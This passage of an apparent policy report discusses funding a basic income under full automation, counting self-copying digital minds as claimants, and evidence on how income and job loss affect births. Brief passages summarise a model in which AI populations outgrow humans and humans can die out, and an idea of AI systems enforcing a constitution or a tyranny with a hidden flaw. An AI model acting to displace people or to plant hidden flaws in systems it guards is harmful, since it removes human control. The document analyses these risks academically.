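A constitutional right to a payment needs no special hardware, but the clause would have to guarantee the payment itself to be useful. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend, which politicians have cut. Even a guaranteed payment would depend on the government obeying its courts and on opponents never having enough votes to amend the clause.

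In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, the philosophers Bostrom and Shulman (2023) doubt that protections of ordinary strength would be enough. If AI speeds up history, so that wars, revolutions and expropriations come as often in the faster time of digital minds as they used to in calendar time, a person would have to survive a great many of them in one lifetime. For example, someone who faces a 1% chance each year of losing everything has a 45% chance of avoiding it for 80 years. At 10% a year, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,600.

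Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems could enforce a constitution permanently, using exact copies of minds committed to it. They add that the same method could preserve a tyranny. The people the system protects would also need to know that no one had hidden a flaw in it. If two sides build it together, the less skilled side may miss a flaw planted by the other. Ordinary recipients would nearly always be the less skilled side. They could design the system alone and let the other side inspect it, but only if they were capable of designing one.

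The terms of a legal guarantee matter as much as its strength. Growiec and colleagues recommend tying a basic income to output, but they expect the owners of capital to then lobby for slower increases. If output grew by 5% a year and payments by only 4.5%, payments would lose about a fifth of their value relative to output in fifty years.

Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Countries would agree to cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax on profits, because they would have to pay before building anything. But the revenue depends on the cap. If one large country left the agreement, or governments issued permits freely to win a race with rivals, permits would become cheap and the dividend would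 shrink.

### What governments and companies did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the US Congress created Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that resemble universal basic capital on a tiny scale. According to the IRS's *Trump Accounts* page, any child under 18 with a valid Social Security number can have one. The government makes a single $1,000 deposit for each US citizen born from 2025 through 2028 if an adult responsible for the child requests it.

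The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Accounts* (2026) explains the other rules. Relatives, employers and others can together add up to $5,000 a year, including up to $2,500 from an employer. Until the year the child turns 18, the money must stay in funds that track an index of US shares and charge no more than 0.1% a year, and almost no withdrawals are allowed. The account then follows the rules for ordinary retirement accounts, so most withdrawals before age 59½ incur a 10% penalty as well as income tax. Exceptions to the penalty include up to $10,000 for a first home and up to $5,000 for the birth or adoption of a child.

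Parents had opened 7 million Trump accounts by late July 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*). In April the Treasury had no plans to open accounts itself because it was worried about breaking privacy laws, but it later did so. *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026) quotes the Treasury secretary as saying that over 60 million more children now had an account. A parent or guardian still has to claim each of these accounts before anyone can add money, so children with disorganised or absent parents are the most likely to miss the $1,000.

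If the $1,000 earns 5% a year after inflation, it grows to about $2,400 by age 18. A family that also adds $5,000 every year would have about $143,000, about 60 times as much. Neither sum would support someone who never had a job. To have $300,000 at 18, a child would need about $125,000 at birth. The accounts may get Americans used to the idea that every child should own some capital, but at present they mostly help families who can afford to save.

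The philanthropists Michael and Susan Dell have pledged to add $250 to the accounts of up to 25 million older children. According to the *Trump Accounts* page from Rep. Taylor's office, these deposits are only for children aged 10 or under in ZIP codes where the median family income is $150,000 or less. Charities can make gifts exempt from the $5,000 limit only if they give the same amount to every account holder of the ages or in the area they choose, so they cannot use these gifts to select individual families by need.

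Britain ran a similar scheme from 2005, putting £250 into an account for each newborn, or £500 for poor families. A new government cut the payments in 2010 and soon ended them to save money. Children who already had accounts kept them, while those born from January 2011 received nothing. Ending an endowment for future children is politically easy because no one loses anything they already own. The American payment will likewise end for children born in 2029 or later unless Congress extends it.

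AI companies have so far contributed ideas, such as the Public Wealth Fund, one of the proposals in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including those who own no investments. The Decoder reports that it would hold long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy, and that OpenAI names itself among the few firms that might otherwise capture the gains. OpenAI suggests no sum and leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide where the initial money would come from. If companies could choose how much to give, the fund would depend on their generosity, at least at first.

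### Who counts as a claimant

Equal payments shrink when the number of claimants grows faster than the fund's total payout, and large families alone can cause that. In a community where women average four children each, each generation would be 1.9 times the size of the last, given a replacement level of 2.1. With 31 years between generations, the community would grow by about 2.1% a year. If it had its own fund and the total payout grew by 1% a year, each member's payment would halve in about 64 years.

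In a common fund, everyone shares the loss, but it may take a long time to appear. Suppose this community makes up 1% of the population, everyone else averages 1.4 children, and all children stay in the group they were born into. The number of claimants falls by two thirds over the first 120 years, so a fixed total payout gives each person three times as much. After that, the community adds more people than the majority loses, and payments per person start to fall. After about 220 years, there are as many claimants as at the start, about 95% of them from the community, and each person's payment has returned to its original level and is still falling.

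AI systems could multiply far faster than people. A single system that doubled its copies every week, with enough hardware to run them, would outnumber the world's 8.2 billion people in 33 weeks. If the law gave each copy an equal claim, each human's share would have halved by then, and a week later it would be down to about a third. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live, towards the running cost of a digital mind. Payments based on who benefits most would favour digital minds even more. They give the example of an energy supply that could sustain either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year.

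To justify limits on copying digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, or a few enthusiasts would bankrupt the welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to support each child, or obtain a permit under a quota. People who could duplicate themselves might have to share one vote with all their copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be fair for humans with these abilities, they may also be fair for digital minds.

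Hendrycks and colleagues would avoid the problem by postponing any decision on AI rights, since granting property and votes to beings that can copy themselves in seconds would be hard to reverse. Postponing would protect human recipients, but any AIs that turned out to be conscious would have no claim of their own. Shulman and Bostrom warn that societies once used similar arguments for privilege to defend the oppression of many human groups.

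Even a state that wanted to include AIs would have trouble counting them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, ask whether an AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection is one agent or eighteen. For legal liability, they propose companies that AIs run but identifiable humans own. Paying benefits to each company would work poorly, because anyone could register more companies to collect more payments. A state could count only the human owners, but then the AIs would again have no claim.

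Separate funds for humans and digital minds would stop copies of digital minds from reducing payments to humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving humanity 0.01% of all resources and digital minds the rest, reasoning that 0.01% of a vast economy could still make everyone rich. Paying each of today's 8.2 billion people $15,000 from 0.01% of output would require an economy about 10,000 times the present size. They later suggest a 10% share of wealth and natural resources for humanity. Making the same payments from 10% of output would require an economy ten times the present size. Humans would still have to divide their share among all their descendants.

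### How each rule treats family size

If every person receives an equal payment from birth, a couple with four children collects six payments and a couple with one child collects three. If each payment is $15,000 a year, another child adds that amount to the household's income and costs every other recipient about two millionths of a dollar. Parents therefore have no financial reason to consider how having another child reduces everyone else's payment. Paying only adults removes the immediate gain to parents, but the child still becomes eligible at 18.

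When shares are inherited, extra children dilute only their own family's holdings. If two parents own one share each, an only child inherits two shares, while each of four children inherits half a share. If everyone marries into families of the same size, after three generations people in the one-child families own eight shares each and people in the four-child families own an eighth of a share each. This 64-fold gap would discourage parents who care about their children's wealth from having large families. The children of anyone who lost their shares would start with nothing.

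In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by giving them shares in new corporations, but they could not sell the shares. Most Alaska Natives then alive received 100 shares, while children born later had to inherit shares or receive them as gifts. Since 1987 shareholders have been able to vote to issue shares to younger people, and several corporations have done so even though it reduced existing owners' dividends. Some of the new shares expire when the holder dies. The existing owners were voting largely for their own children and grandchildren, so this is weak evidence that the owners of an AI economy would give shares to strangers.

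An endowment at birth gives each child capital regardless of what the parents own. Parents cannot spend it, so it encourages larger families less than a yearly payment to the household would. If shares returned to a common pool at death and the state reissued them to newborns, each endowment would be larger when fewer children were born. At 1.4 children per woman, each newborn would eventually receive about one and a half times as many shares as a member of the previous generation did, and at four children, about half as many. The financial reward for having a child would therefore rise as the birth rate fell, although people might not respond to it.

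### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it relies on | How it could be undone | How it treats the unborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Continued generosity of owners | Donors lose interest or agree to stop | No claim |
| Universal basic income | Voters who control a state that can tax owners | Repeal, inflation, companies leaving | Equal payment at birth or adulthood; more births dilute it if the total is fixed |
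| Basic income indexed to output, with constitutional protection | Courts the government obeys; honest statistics | Amendment, weaker indexing, a coup | Same, with a stronger legal claim |
| Permit auctions with a Citizen's Dividend | International cap and inspections | A country leaves; permits become cheap | Equal share of the revenue if the law includes them |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Honest managers and politicians who pay out the returns | Bad investments, diverted income, seizure abroad | Common owners, but only if earlier generations preserve the capital |
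| Universal basic capital | Property law and a ban on sales | Sales, loans, expropriation, dilution by new shares | Depends on inheritance or the issue of new shares |
| Endowments at birth | New money for each generation | The state stops paying for later births | A separate holding for each child while the scheme lasts |
| Keys to computing power | Locks on all new chips; short leases | Unlocked chips, long leases, theft of keys | Nothing unless the state reserves or reissues keys |
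| Capital with switch-off devices | Working switches and owners who act together | Hacking, disarmament, replacement machines | Inherit the machines or need new ones |

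## Theories of childbearing when no one needs to work

People usually want more of most things as they get richer, yet for over a century richer countries and richer families had fewer children. In eleven countries that are now rich, the total fertility rate was between four and five for most of the nineteenth century and has been roughly between 1.4 and 2.1 since the late twentieth (Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues 2023, *The economics of fertility*).

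*An Economic Analysis of Fertility* (Becker, 1960) treats children as something parents choose, weighing them against other uses of their money. Later economists added parents' time. In this theory, births can fall even if people care about children as much as before. If this theory is right, the effect of full automation on births depends on how automation changes the money and time children require and the appeal of the alternatives.

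### Why higher wages can lower births

In a simple version of the theory, a couple faces this budget:

c + g·n = v + w(1 − φn)

The couple has n children, spends g on goods for each of them, and spends c on everything else. One parent, usually the mother, could earn w by working full time, but each child takes up a fraction φ of that time. All the couple's other income, such as the father's pay or a transfer, is v. Moving the lost wages to the left-hand side gives:

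c + (g + φw)·n = v + w

The full price of a child is therefore g + φw. When w rises, the couple can afford more, but each child also costs more. In one version that Doepke and colleagues use, the couple always devotes the same share k of its potential income, v + w, to children:

n = k(v + w) / (g + φw)

Suppose k is a quarter and, averaged over the couple's adult lives, the father earns $50,000 a year and the mother could earn $20,000. Each child needs $3,000 of goods a year and takes a fifth of the mother's working time. A child costs $7,000 a year, and the couple has 2.5 children. If the mother's potential pay doubles, the couple's potential income rises by 29%, but the price of a child rises by 57%, so the couple has about two children. If the father's pay rises by $20,000 instead, the price of a child stays the same and the couple has 3.2 children.

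Full automation would reduce w to zero. If the couple then lived on a transfer of $50,000, the formula would give more than four children. The basic theory therefore predicts a baby boom when people lose their wages but keep a good income, the opposite of what the comfort objection predicts.

In the formula, however, a parent's time is worth only the wage it could earn. Even if no employer would pay for an hour of it, the parent could still spend that hour on friends, sport or games. In his Nobel lecture, Becker pointed out that goods had multiplied in rich countries while the time to enjoy them had not, so time becomes more valuable as goods become more abundant.

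### Fewer children, with more spent on each

Becker's original answer to the puzzle was that parents also choose how much to spend on each child, which he called the child's "quality". A family that wants $5,000 of lessons a year for every child pays $5,000 if it has one and $20,000 if it has four. The more parents want to spend on each child, the more another child costs. Education was a large part of this cost, partly because children at school could not earn.

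In Doepke and colleagues' version, a number γ between 0 and 1 measures how much a child gains from extra schooling. As long as parents pay for some schooling and nothing else changes, the number of children they have is proportional to 1 − γ, so births rise by half if γ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. In *Human Capital, Fertility, and Economic Growth*, Becker, Murphy and Tamura derive two stable outcomes from a similar trade-off. Families are large and invest little in each child when skills are scarce and bring low returns, but are small and invest heavily when skills are abundant.

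Schooling would no longer lead to a job under full automation, so this theory also predicts larger families. The effect may be small in rich countries, though, because the trade-off between having more children and educating each one well seems to have mostly disappeared there. Doepke and colleagues cite studies of twins, whose birth gives parents one more child than they planned. An extra child reduced children's education in India and China but made almost no difference in Norway or Israel, where the state provides good schools.

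Parents also pay for education to improve their children's standing. South Korean families, for example, buy evening and weekend classes to help their children compete for places at a few leading universities. Machines cannot increase the number of places at the top, so one family's extra spending helps its child only by displacing another. Parents without jobs might put even more time and money into this contest and keep their families small to afford it. Cheap AI tutors would not necessarily raise birth rates. In Doepke and colleagues' model, cheaper schooling leads parents to buy more of it for each child and to have fewer children, as long as they still value its benefits.

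### Children as support in old age

Parents without pensions often depend on their grown children for money and care. A reliable basic income would replace the money and robots could provide much of the care, which would remove an incentive to have children. Pensions have already removed most of that incentive in rich countries, so the effect would be greatest where old people still live with their families.

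People who doubted that the payments would last might want children as insurance. But children with no wages could offer little more than a share of their own payments, which would probably stop when their parents' did.

Becker and Barro, in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, model parents who care about their children's welfare. In their model, fertility rises with the interest rate and falls when social security grows or technology improves faster. An AI boom could bring larger transfers, faster progress and higher interest rates together, so fertility could rise or fall.

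### When careers and families became easier to combine

Among rich countries, the tendency for higher incomes to go with lower fertility has largely disappeared. Doepke and colleagues compare 22 of them and find that the richer ones had lower fertility until the mid-1980s but have had higher fertility since 1987. Countries where more women worked also had fewer births in 1980 (a correlation of about −0.5) but more births within a decade (about +0.75).

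Doepke and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in how easily women can combine a career with a family. Public childcare, flexible jobs, fathers who share the work at home and social acceptance of working mothers all make this easier. Where these are missing, some women leave work and others have fewer children, so women's employment and births are both low. Couples also tend to have a child only if both partners want one, and women are more often opposed in countries where men do little childcare. Fertility was at least 1.8 in the five countries where men did the most housework and childcare, and below 1.5 in the five where they did the least.

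Full automation would remove the conflict between careers and raising children, because people would no longer have careers. Births might then rise most in countries where that conflict is worst. But even where women could most easily combine a career with children, fertility was only close to replacement level, so this evidence suggests a modest rise and gives little reason to expect large families.

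Careers also affect when people have children. A woman whose pay will grow with experience has a reason to establish her career first, though she risks finding later that she cannot conceive. Among American women born between 1938 and 1947, 23% were childless at 27, compared with 44% of those born between 1958 and 1967. Without careers, people who want children would have less reason to wait.

Longer lives could give people a new reason to postpone having children. If they expected to stay healthy to 120 and medicine let them have children at 60, they could put off the decision for decades. Births would fall during the delay even if each person eventually had as many children. Better fertility treatment would not fully make up for postponement. Doepke and colleagues describe a model in which universal access to IVF reverses only about a third of the fall in births caused by less secure incomes,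 partly because women who can rely on IVF wait even longer.

### Machines that do the childcare

Raising a child would take less of parents' time if machines did more of the work. The closest evidence comes from parents who pay other people to do it. Research cited by Doepke and colleagues found that college-educated women had more children in American cities where immigration made childcare and housekeeping cheaper. The evidence on household appliances is less clear. Some economists credit washing machines and refrigerators with part of the baby boom after the Second World War, but others object that births did not rise more in the American counties where appliances and electricity spread fastest.

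Childcare may also be among the last household jobs that machines take over. In a survey reported by Adserà (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan estimated that within ten years machines could take over 44% of the time people spend on housework but only 28% of the time they spend caring for others. Adserà notes that no one knows how willing parents will be to leave children with machines.

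### Better alternatives to having children

Machines could also provide entertainment and companionship that people prefer to family life. They would compete with partners as well as with children, and people who never form a couple seldom become parents. Adserà cites research finding that robots worsened men's job prospects in the United States and made them less attractive as husbands. That disadvantage might disappear once no man had a job, but men would then have to compete with machines as well as with each other.

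Making children cheaper to raise can therefore have the opposite effect on births from giving people better alternatives to parenthood. Suppose raising a child would cost a parent $30,000 a year, made up of $20,000 in wages lost by working 1,000 fewer hours at $20 an hour and $10,000 in spending. The parent would pay up to $32,000 a year to have the child, and so has one.

| Yearly cost of a child | Today | Work automated | Work and care automated | Better alternatives too |
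|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost wages | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Spending | $10,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Free time given up | Already counted as wages | 1,000 hours at $10 | 400 hours at $10 | 400 hours at $80 |
| Total | $30,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 | $36,000 |

In the second column, the parent has so much free time that an extra hour is worth only $10. Machine care reduces both the spending and the hours, and the child costs $8,000. But if games, travel and companions become so good that the parent would pay $80 to keep an hour free, a child costs more than it does today and the parent decides not to have one.

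In this example, the parent would stop wanting a child once an hour of free time was worth more than $70. Without machine care, the limit would be $22, because a child would take up more hours. With machine care, entertainment would therefore have to be much better before the parent preferred it to having a child. A parent could leave all the care to machines, but would then never see the child and would lose much of what made having one worthwhile. Machine companions could also make a child seem less valuable. If they provided most of the company that the parent wanted from a child, the child might be worth only $7,000 a year, and the parent would decline to have one even at a cost of $8,000.

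For people with so much money that only time limits them, the same kind of model gives:

n = a / (φ(a + b))

Here a is how much they care about having children, b is how much they care about other uses of their time, and φ is the share of their adult time that each child takes. With a = 1, b = 4 and φ = 0.1, they have two children. If machines halve φ, they have four. If b then rises to 14, they have 1.3. Income does not appear in the formula, so for people this rich a larger basic income would not change the number of births.

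| Change under full automation | Likely effect on births | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting no longer costs wages | Up | Strong for the past; weaker in rich countries today |
| Careers no longer conflict with family or delay it | Up, probably modestly | Moderate, mostly from comparing countries |
| Machines do childcare and housework | Up | Moderate for paid childcare; disputed for appliances |
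| Children are no longer needed for support in old age | Down, mainly in poorer countries | Clear in theory; little left to lose where pensions are generous |
| Schooling no longer leads to jobs | Up | Clear in theory; little sign of the trade-off in rich countries |
| Parents still compete for status | Down | Plausible, but untested without jobs |
| Entertainment and companions improve | Down | Speculative |
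| People live much longer | Later births, and fewer during the delay | Mostly from models |

### Formal models of AI and births

Few formal models include both AI and births. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), households choose how many children to have, and each child takes about 19% of the household's time, which machines cannot reduce. A temporary improvement in AI raises wages by about 0.03%, and fertility rises very slightly because households are richer. An increase in life expectancy lowers fertility by about 0.2% because people save more for a longer retirement. When the two kinds of change are equally large, changes in life expectancy account for 99.9% of the variation in fertility.

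These results apply to an economy where AI raises wages. If AI replaces workers easily enough, wages and fertility both fall. This happens when the elasticity of substitution is above about 3, meaning that firms use over 3% more AI relative to labour when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. Yango considers such a high elasticity implausible on present evidence, but full automation would imply a much higher one.

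The simple formula predicted more births when wages vanished, because the couple received a generous transfer. Yango's households have no basic income, so falling wages make them poorer, which reduces births by more than the lower cost of their time raises them. This difference suggests that automation's effect on births could depend heavily on whether people without wages get a share of the gains. Yango's model also starts far from present birth rates, because it sets fertility at two children per household but counts each child as a future household, so the workforce doubles every generation.

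Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, leave out parents' choices. They assume that the human population grows in each generation at the rate:

γ + Λ·[f·β₊ − (1 − f)·β₋]

In this formula, γ is the growth rate without AI, which they assume is positive. A share f of AI activity serves people, at some cost to the AIs' own replication, and the rest only helps AIs replicate. The two β terms measure how much the first kind of activity helps human growth and how much the second kind harms it. Λ increases as AIs become more numerous relative to people. Setting growth to zero at the highest value of Λ gives the share of helpful activity that people need to survive:

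f = (β₋ − γ/Λ) / (β₊ + β₋)

If both β terms and the highest Λ are 1 and γ is 0.1, the required share is 45%. Lo and Zhao prove that if AIs can multiply without human help faster than people can, both populations grow without limit when f is above the required share, and the human population shrinks to zero when f is below it.

In the model, natural selection among AIs determines f. Copies of the same AI can all fail at once, and people may choose to restore those that helped them, so helping people is a kind of insurance. But if restoration is the only reward, selection supports only limited help. If such failures occur in 2% of AI generations and helping uses 5% of an AI's resources, f can be at most 40%, which is too low for people to survive in the example above.

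People are safer if AIs need them to recover from failures. Lo and Zhao show that the human population then cannot fall to zero, because fewer people can restore fewer AIs, which reduces the harm from AI. This protection depends on γ being positive. If people had too few children to replace themselves even without AI, the population would keep falling after the last AI had failed.

The model also assumes that AI activity that serves people always helps their population grow. An AI companion that people love, but that leads them to have fewer children, fits neither category. The model is therefore useful for understanding competition between people and AIs but is of little use for assessing the comfort objection.

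Falling births may also speed up automation. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, find that countries and regions with lower birth rates produce more patents for labour-saving technology, and they argue that a shortage of young workers encourages firms to develop it. The two trends would reinforce each other if automation lowered births further, but if automation raised births, the shortage of workers would eventually ease.

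### Fun toys or large families

In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Sumner thinks fertility could go to either extreme. He imagines robots with human-level intelligence doing almost every job, while everyone lives like a billionaire, except that not everyone can have exclusive goods such as oceanfront homes. People might have "so many fun toys to play with" that they had even fewer children. Or technology might make raising children so cheap and enjoyable that large families became the centre of life and gave it meaning.

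Sumner became sceptical of population forecasts when those of Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, turned out to be wrong. He also questions whether China's one-child policy had much effect. The birth rate rose after the government introduced the policy in 1980 and did not return to its 1980 level until 1993. When the government ended the policy, births increased briefly and then fell steeply.

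In his case for large families, he suggests that people might want children more once they have no jobs to give them a purpose, which a calculation of costs can miss. In the last formula, doubling a from 1 to 2 while b stays at 4 and φ at 0.1 raises the number of children from 2 to 3.3. Nobody knows whether losing work would have this effect, or whether people would find purpose in games and hobbies instead.

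Some people could also have more children when they don't need to work, while others have fewer. A minority with large families could then come to outnumber the rest over several generations, as in the earlier example of the common fund.

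## Experiments and natural experiments on income, work and births

In theory, people would have more children if they lost their wages but kept a good income, and fewer if better uses of their time appeared. No one can test this on a whole society, but researchers can study parts of it. Lotteries hand out large sums at random, some communities pay every member a regular income, and factory closures take away people's jobs regardless of their family plans.

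### Lottery winners

In *Fortunate Families?*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) followed about 77,000 Swedes who were 18 to 44 when they took part in one of three lotteries. They compared people who had the same chance of winning, such as players with equal numbers of tickets in the same draw, so only luck determined who won a large prize. Population registers recorded the players' children for up to ten years.

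A prize of 1 million kronor, about $140,000, was worth more than five years of a typical Swede's disposable income. Men who won that much had 0.056 more children over the next ten years, an increase of about 14%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.003 to 0.109. The estimate for women was smaller, and both that estimate and the gap between the sexes could be due to chance. The gap was widest among winners over 35, an age at which women's fertility declines faster than men's.

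Money seems to have helped poorer men marry. The same prize made single men 4.7 percentage points more likely to marry within five years, a 30% increase that came mainly from men with below-median incomes. It made little difference to whether single women married. Married women who won were nearly twice as likely to divorce within two years, though not within ten. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that extra time spent married explains 20% to 40% of the increase in births to male winners.

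*The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility* (Tsai, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied about 407,000 lottery winners aged 20 to 44 in Taiwan. A prize of about $165,000 led to 0.06 more children within six years, an increase of roughly 20%. Most of these were first children. Winners who were already parents were more likely to buy homes in areas that send many students to leading universities, or to send their children abroad to study. This fits Becker's idea that parents may spend extra money on the children they have. As in Sweden, winning made single men more likely to marry but had no such effect on single women.

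Winning the lottery led Americans to have children sooner, but five years later it had not measurably changed the total number of births for men or women. Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, used tax records for 888,000 people who won at least $1,000 between the ages of 25 and 44. Because they did not know which lottery each person had played, they compared changes after large and small prizes, and used people who won years later to correct for other differences between the two groups of winners. Each $100,000 won raised the chance of a birth in the following year by 0.4 percentage points, or 0.9 points for people without children.

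New parents in the comparison group were four times as likely to be working or studying as to be doing neither. Among the births that the prizes brought forward into that first year, parents who did neither outnumbered the others by nearly two to one. Bulman and colleagues conclude that some couples had been waiting until one of them could afford to stay at home with a baby. Full automation with a generous transfer would remove that reason to wait, but on this evidence it would not make families larger.

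Cesarini and colleagues put the three sets of results on a common scale. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their figures.

| Country | Extra children per $100,000, about five years after winning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.021 | 0.003 to 0.039 |
| Taiwan | 0.014 | 0.006 to 0.021 |
| United States | 0.001 | −0.009 to 0.010 |
| Combined | 0.010 | 0.004 to 0.015 |

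The differences between countries may be real. Bulman and colleagues restricted their sample to prizes like the Swedish ones and still found no difference between men and women, so they suspect that law and social customs matter. Tsai and colleagues point out that winning led to marriage in all three countries, but marriage led to more children only in Sweden and Taiwan.

Over ten years, male and female Swedish lottery winners together had 0.033 more children for each $140,000 won, compared with an average of 0.39, an increase of about 8%. Earlier in this report, a person needed $300,000 of capital to receive $15,000 a year. As a rough calculation, if births kept rising in proportion to the prize, that sum would raise them by about 18%, and a total fertility rate of 1.4 would become about 1.65. On the American estimate, it would stay close to 1.4. Much larger sums might do more, but in Taiwan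 the response per dollar shrank for very large prizes. In the United States, only prizes above $1 million led to larger families, and that result was only marginally significant.

Farm families once responded more strongly. In 1832 the state of Georgia gave away land by lottery, and the average winning plot was worth about five years of an unskilled labourer's pay. Bleakley and Ferrie, cited by Cesarini and colleagues, found that winners had 0.18 more children than losers over the following 18 years. But children could work on a farm, so land made them more useful to their parents, which a share in an automated economy would not do.

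A lottery also makes winners richer than their neighbours, which a universal payment would not do. If women prefer men who rank above other men, a winner's marriage prospects improve at his rivals' expense, and paying everyone would leave marriage rates about the same. If couples instead wait to marry until they feel secure, paying everyone should lead to more marriages. Cesarini and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right.

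### When everyone in a community is paid

Alaska pays its residents equal dividends, which hardly change anyone's income rank. *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility* (Cowan and Douds, 2022) found that larger dividends led to more births over the next two years, especially among poorer women and those having their first child. In another comparison, Alaska had 11.3 more births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 from 1982 to 1988 than a weighted average of other states predicted, an increase of 13%.

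That increase looks too large for the money involved. The dividend ranged from about $330 to $830 a year between 1983 and 1988, whereas $140,000 raised births by only about 8% in Sweden. Alaska had also abolished its income tax in 1980 and was spending heavily from its new oil revenue, so the dividend was not the only change. The dividend is also partly a payment for having children, because parents collect their children's dividends.

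Some of the extra births would also have happened anyway, only later. Demographers approximate the effect of timing on the total fertility rate as:

observed rate = completed fertility × (1 − r)

Here r is the yearly change in mothers' average age at birth. If every woman has two children but the average age falls by a tenth of a year each year, r is −0.1 and the observed rate is 2.2, although no woman has had an extra child. The rate returns to two when the average age stops falling.

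Luo and Zhou (2026) used survey data from 1976 to 2025 to separate the effect of Alaska's dividend on when women had children from its effect on how many they had. They found that the dividend led women to have children at younger ages, which inflated yearly birth rates. Completed fertility also rose, by about 0.1 children per woman in the first generations to receive the dividend and by less in later ones. Part of this result is a projection, because many of the younger women can still have children.

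The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has paid its members a share of casino profits since 1996. The payments, about $100,000 per person over the first eleven years, are much larger than Alaska's. The tribe holds children's payments in trust until they finish high school or turn 21, so parents do not get extra cash straight away for having a baby.

In *Casino-based cash transfers and fertility among the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians*, Singh, Gemmill and Bruckner (2023) counted monthly conceptions that led to live births from 1990 to 2006, using births to white women in the same counties to account for local trends. Cherokee women aged 20 and over averaged 9.4 such conceptions a month. There were about 1.7 more than expected one month after a payment and 1.6 more three months after. The first increase came mainly from women who had no children yet.

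The evidence is thin. Singh and colleagues tested eight combinations of age group and month, and two were statistically significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce two or more such results about 6% of the time. Comparing months also cannot show whether Cherokee women had more children in the end, because a couple who conceive in January instead of May add to January's count without having a larger family.

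### Randomised trials

Few trials of guaranteed income have recorded births. *A Research Note on Unconditional Cash Transfers and Fertility* (Costanzo, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports on Baby's First Years, which recruited 1,000 American mothers just after they had given birth, all with incomes below the poverty line. The researchers randomly chose 400 to receive $333 a month, which raised their income by 18% on average. The other 600 received $20 a month.

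Three years later, 25.8% of the mothers who received the larger payment had had another baby, compared with 23.7% of the others. After adjusting for small differences between the groups, Costanzo and colleagues put the effect at 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +7. The trial therefore rules out a very large increase, but not a smaller one that would still be useful. Among mothers who lived with a partner at the start, those who received the larger payment were 7 percentage points more likely to have had another baby after two years. The larger payment made no difference among mothers without a partner. Money may help couples who already want another child but do little for people who have no one to raise it with. All the women were already mothers, so the trial could not measure the effect on first births, which rose most after payments in Taiwan and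 Alaska.

In the 1970s several American sites tested a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income falls below a set level. Costanzo and colleagues describe the effects on births as inconsistent. At one site the payments seemed to lower births, at another they had no effect, and at a third the results were mixed. *COVID-19 emergency cash transfer and pregnancy in Brazil* reports that a trial in Zambia of unconditional payments to families with a child had no significant effect on births.

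Cash can also delay births. In Malawi, where some girls marry early because their families are poor, Sarah Baird and colleagues ran a trial that paid teenage girls and their parents for two years. Girls who received the money without conditions were less likely to marry or become pregnant during the trial. Two years after the payments stopped, the difference had disappeared. A secure income could reduce births where women have children because they have few other ways to support themselves.

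### Payments for having a child

Payments for having a child reduce the cost of having one, so they should raise births more than unconditional payments do. Between 1988 and 1997, the Canadian province of Quebec paid families for each new baby, eventually up to 8,000 Canadian dollars for a third or later child. The economist Kevin Milligan estimated that births rose by about 12% among eligible families and by about 25% among those who qualified for the largest payment. Spain paid €2,500 per birth from 2007 through 2010. Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová found that births rose by about 3% when the payment began and fell by about 6% after it ended.

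Much of the response to such payments seems to be in the timing of births. Singh and colleagues cite a review of family policy in rich countries by Thévenon and Gauthier, who largely conclude that financial transfers lead people to have children earlier but not to have more of them. Payments per child may also encourage parents to have another child without leading childless people to start a family. In Argentina, a monthly per-child payment increased births in poor households that already had a child but had no significant effect on first births.

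Thomas Malthus similarly claimed that English poor relief, which in many parishes rose with the number of children, encouraged births. George Boyer tested this in *Malthus Was Right after All* (1989) by comparing birth rates across parishes in south-eastern England between 1826 and 1830. Parishes that paid child allowances had higher birth rates, even after he adjusted for differences in income and housing. However, parishes did not adopt allowances at random, and those with many large families had more reason to pay them. The historian James Huzel had earlier compared parishes with and without allowances and found no support for Malthus. The recipients were mostly low-paid farm labourers, so Boyer's result is about helping working parents with the cost of a child.

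A universal basic income of $15,000 a year, paid from birth, would bring parents $270,000 for each child by age 18, far more than Quebec or Spain ever offered. Lottery results could therefore understate the effect of such an income on births. They would be a better guide if only adults received the income, or if the state kept children's payments in trust as the Cherokee do.

### Losing a job

When a factory or office closes, people lose their jobs for reasons that have little to do with their family plans, so economists compare them with similar workers whose employers stayed open. Kristiina Huttunen and Jenni Kellokumpu (2016) did this for couples in Finland and found about three fewer births for every 100 women who lost a job, mainly because highly educated women had fewer children. Men's job losses had no significant effect on the number of children their partners eventually had.

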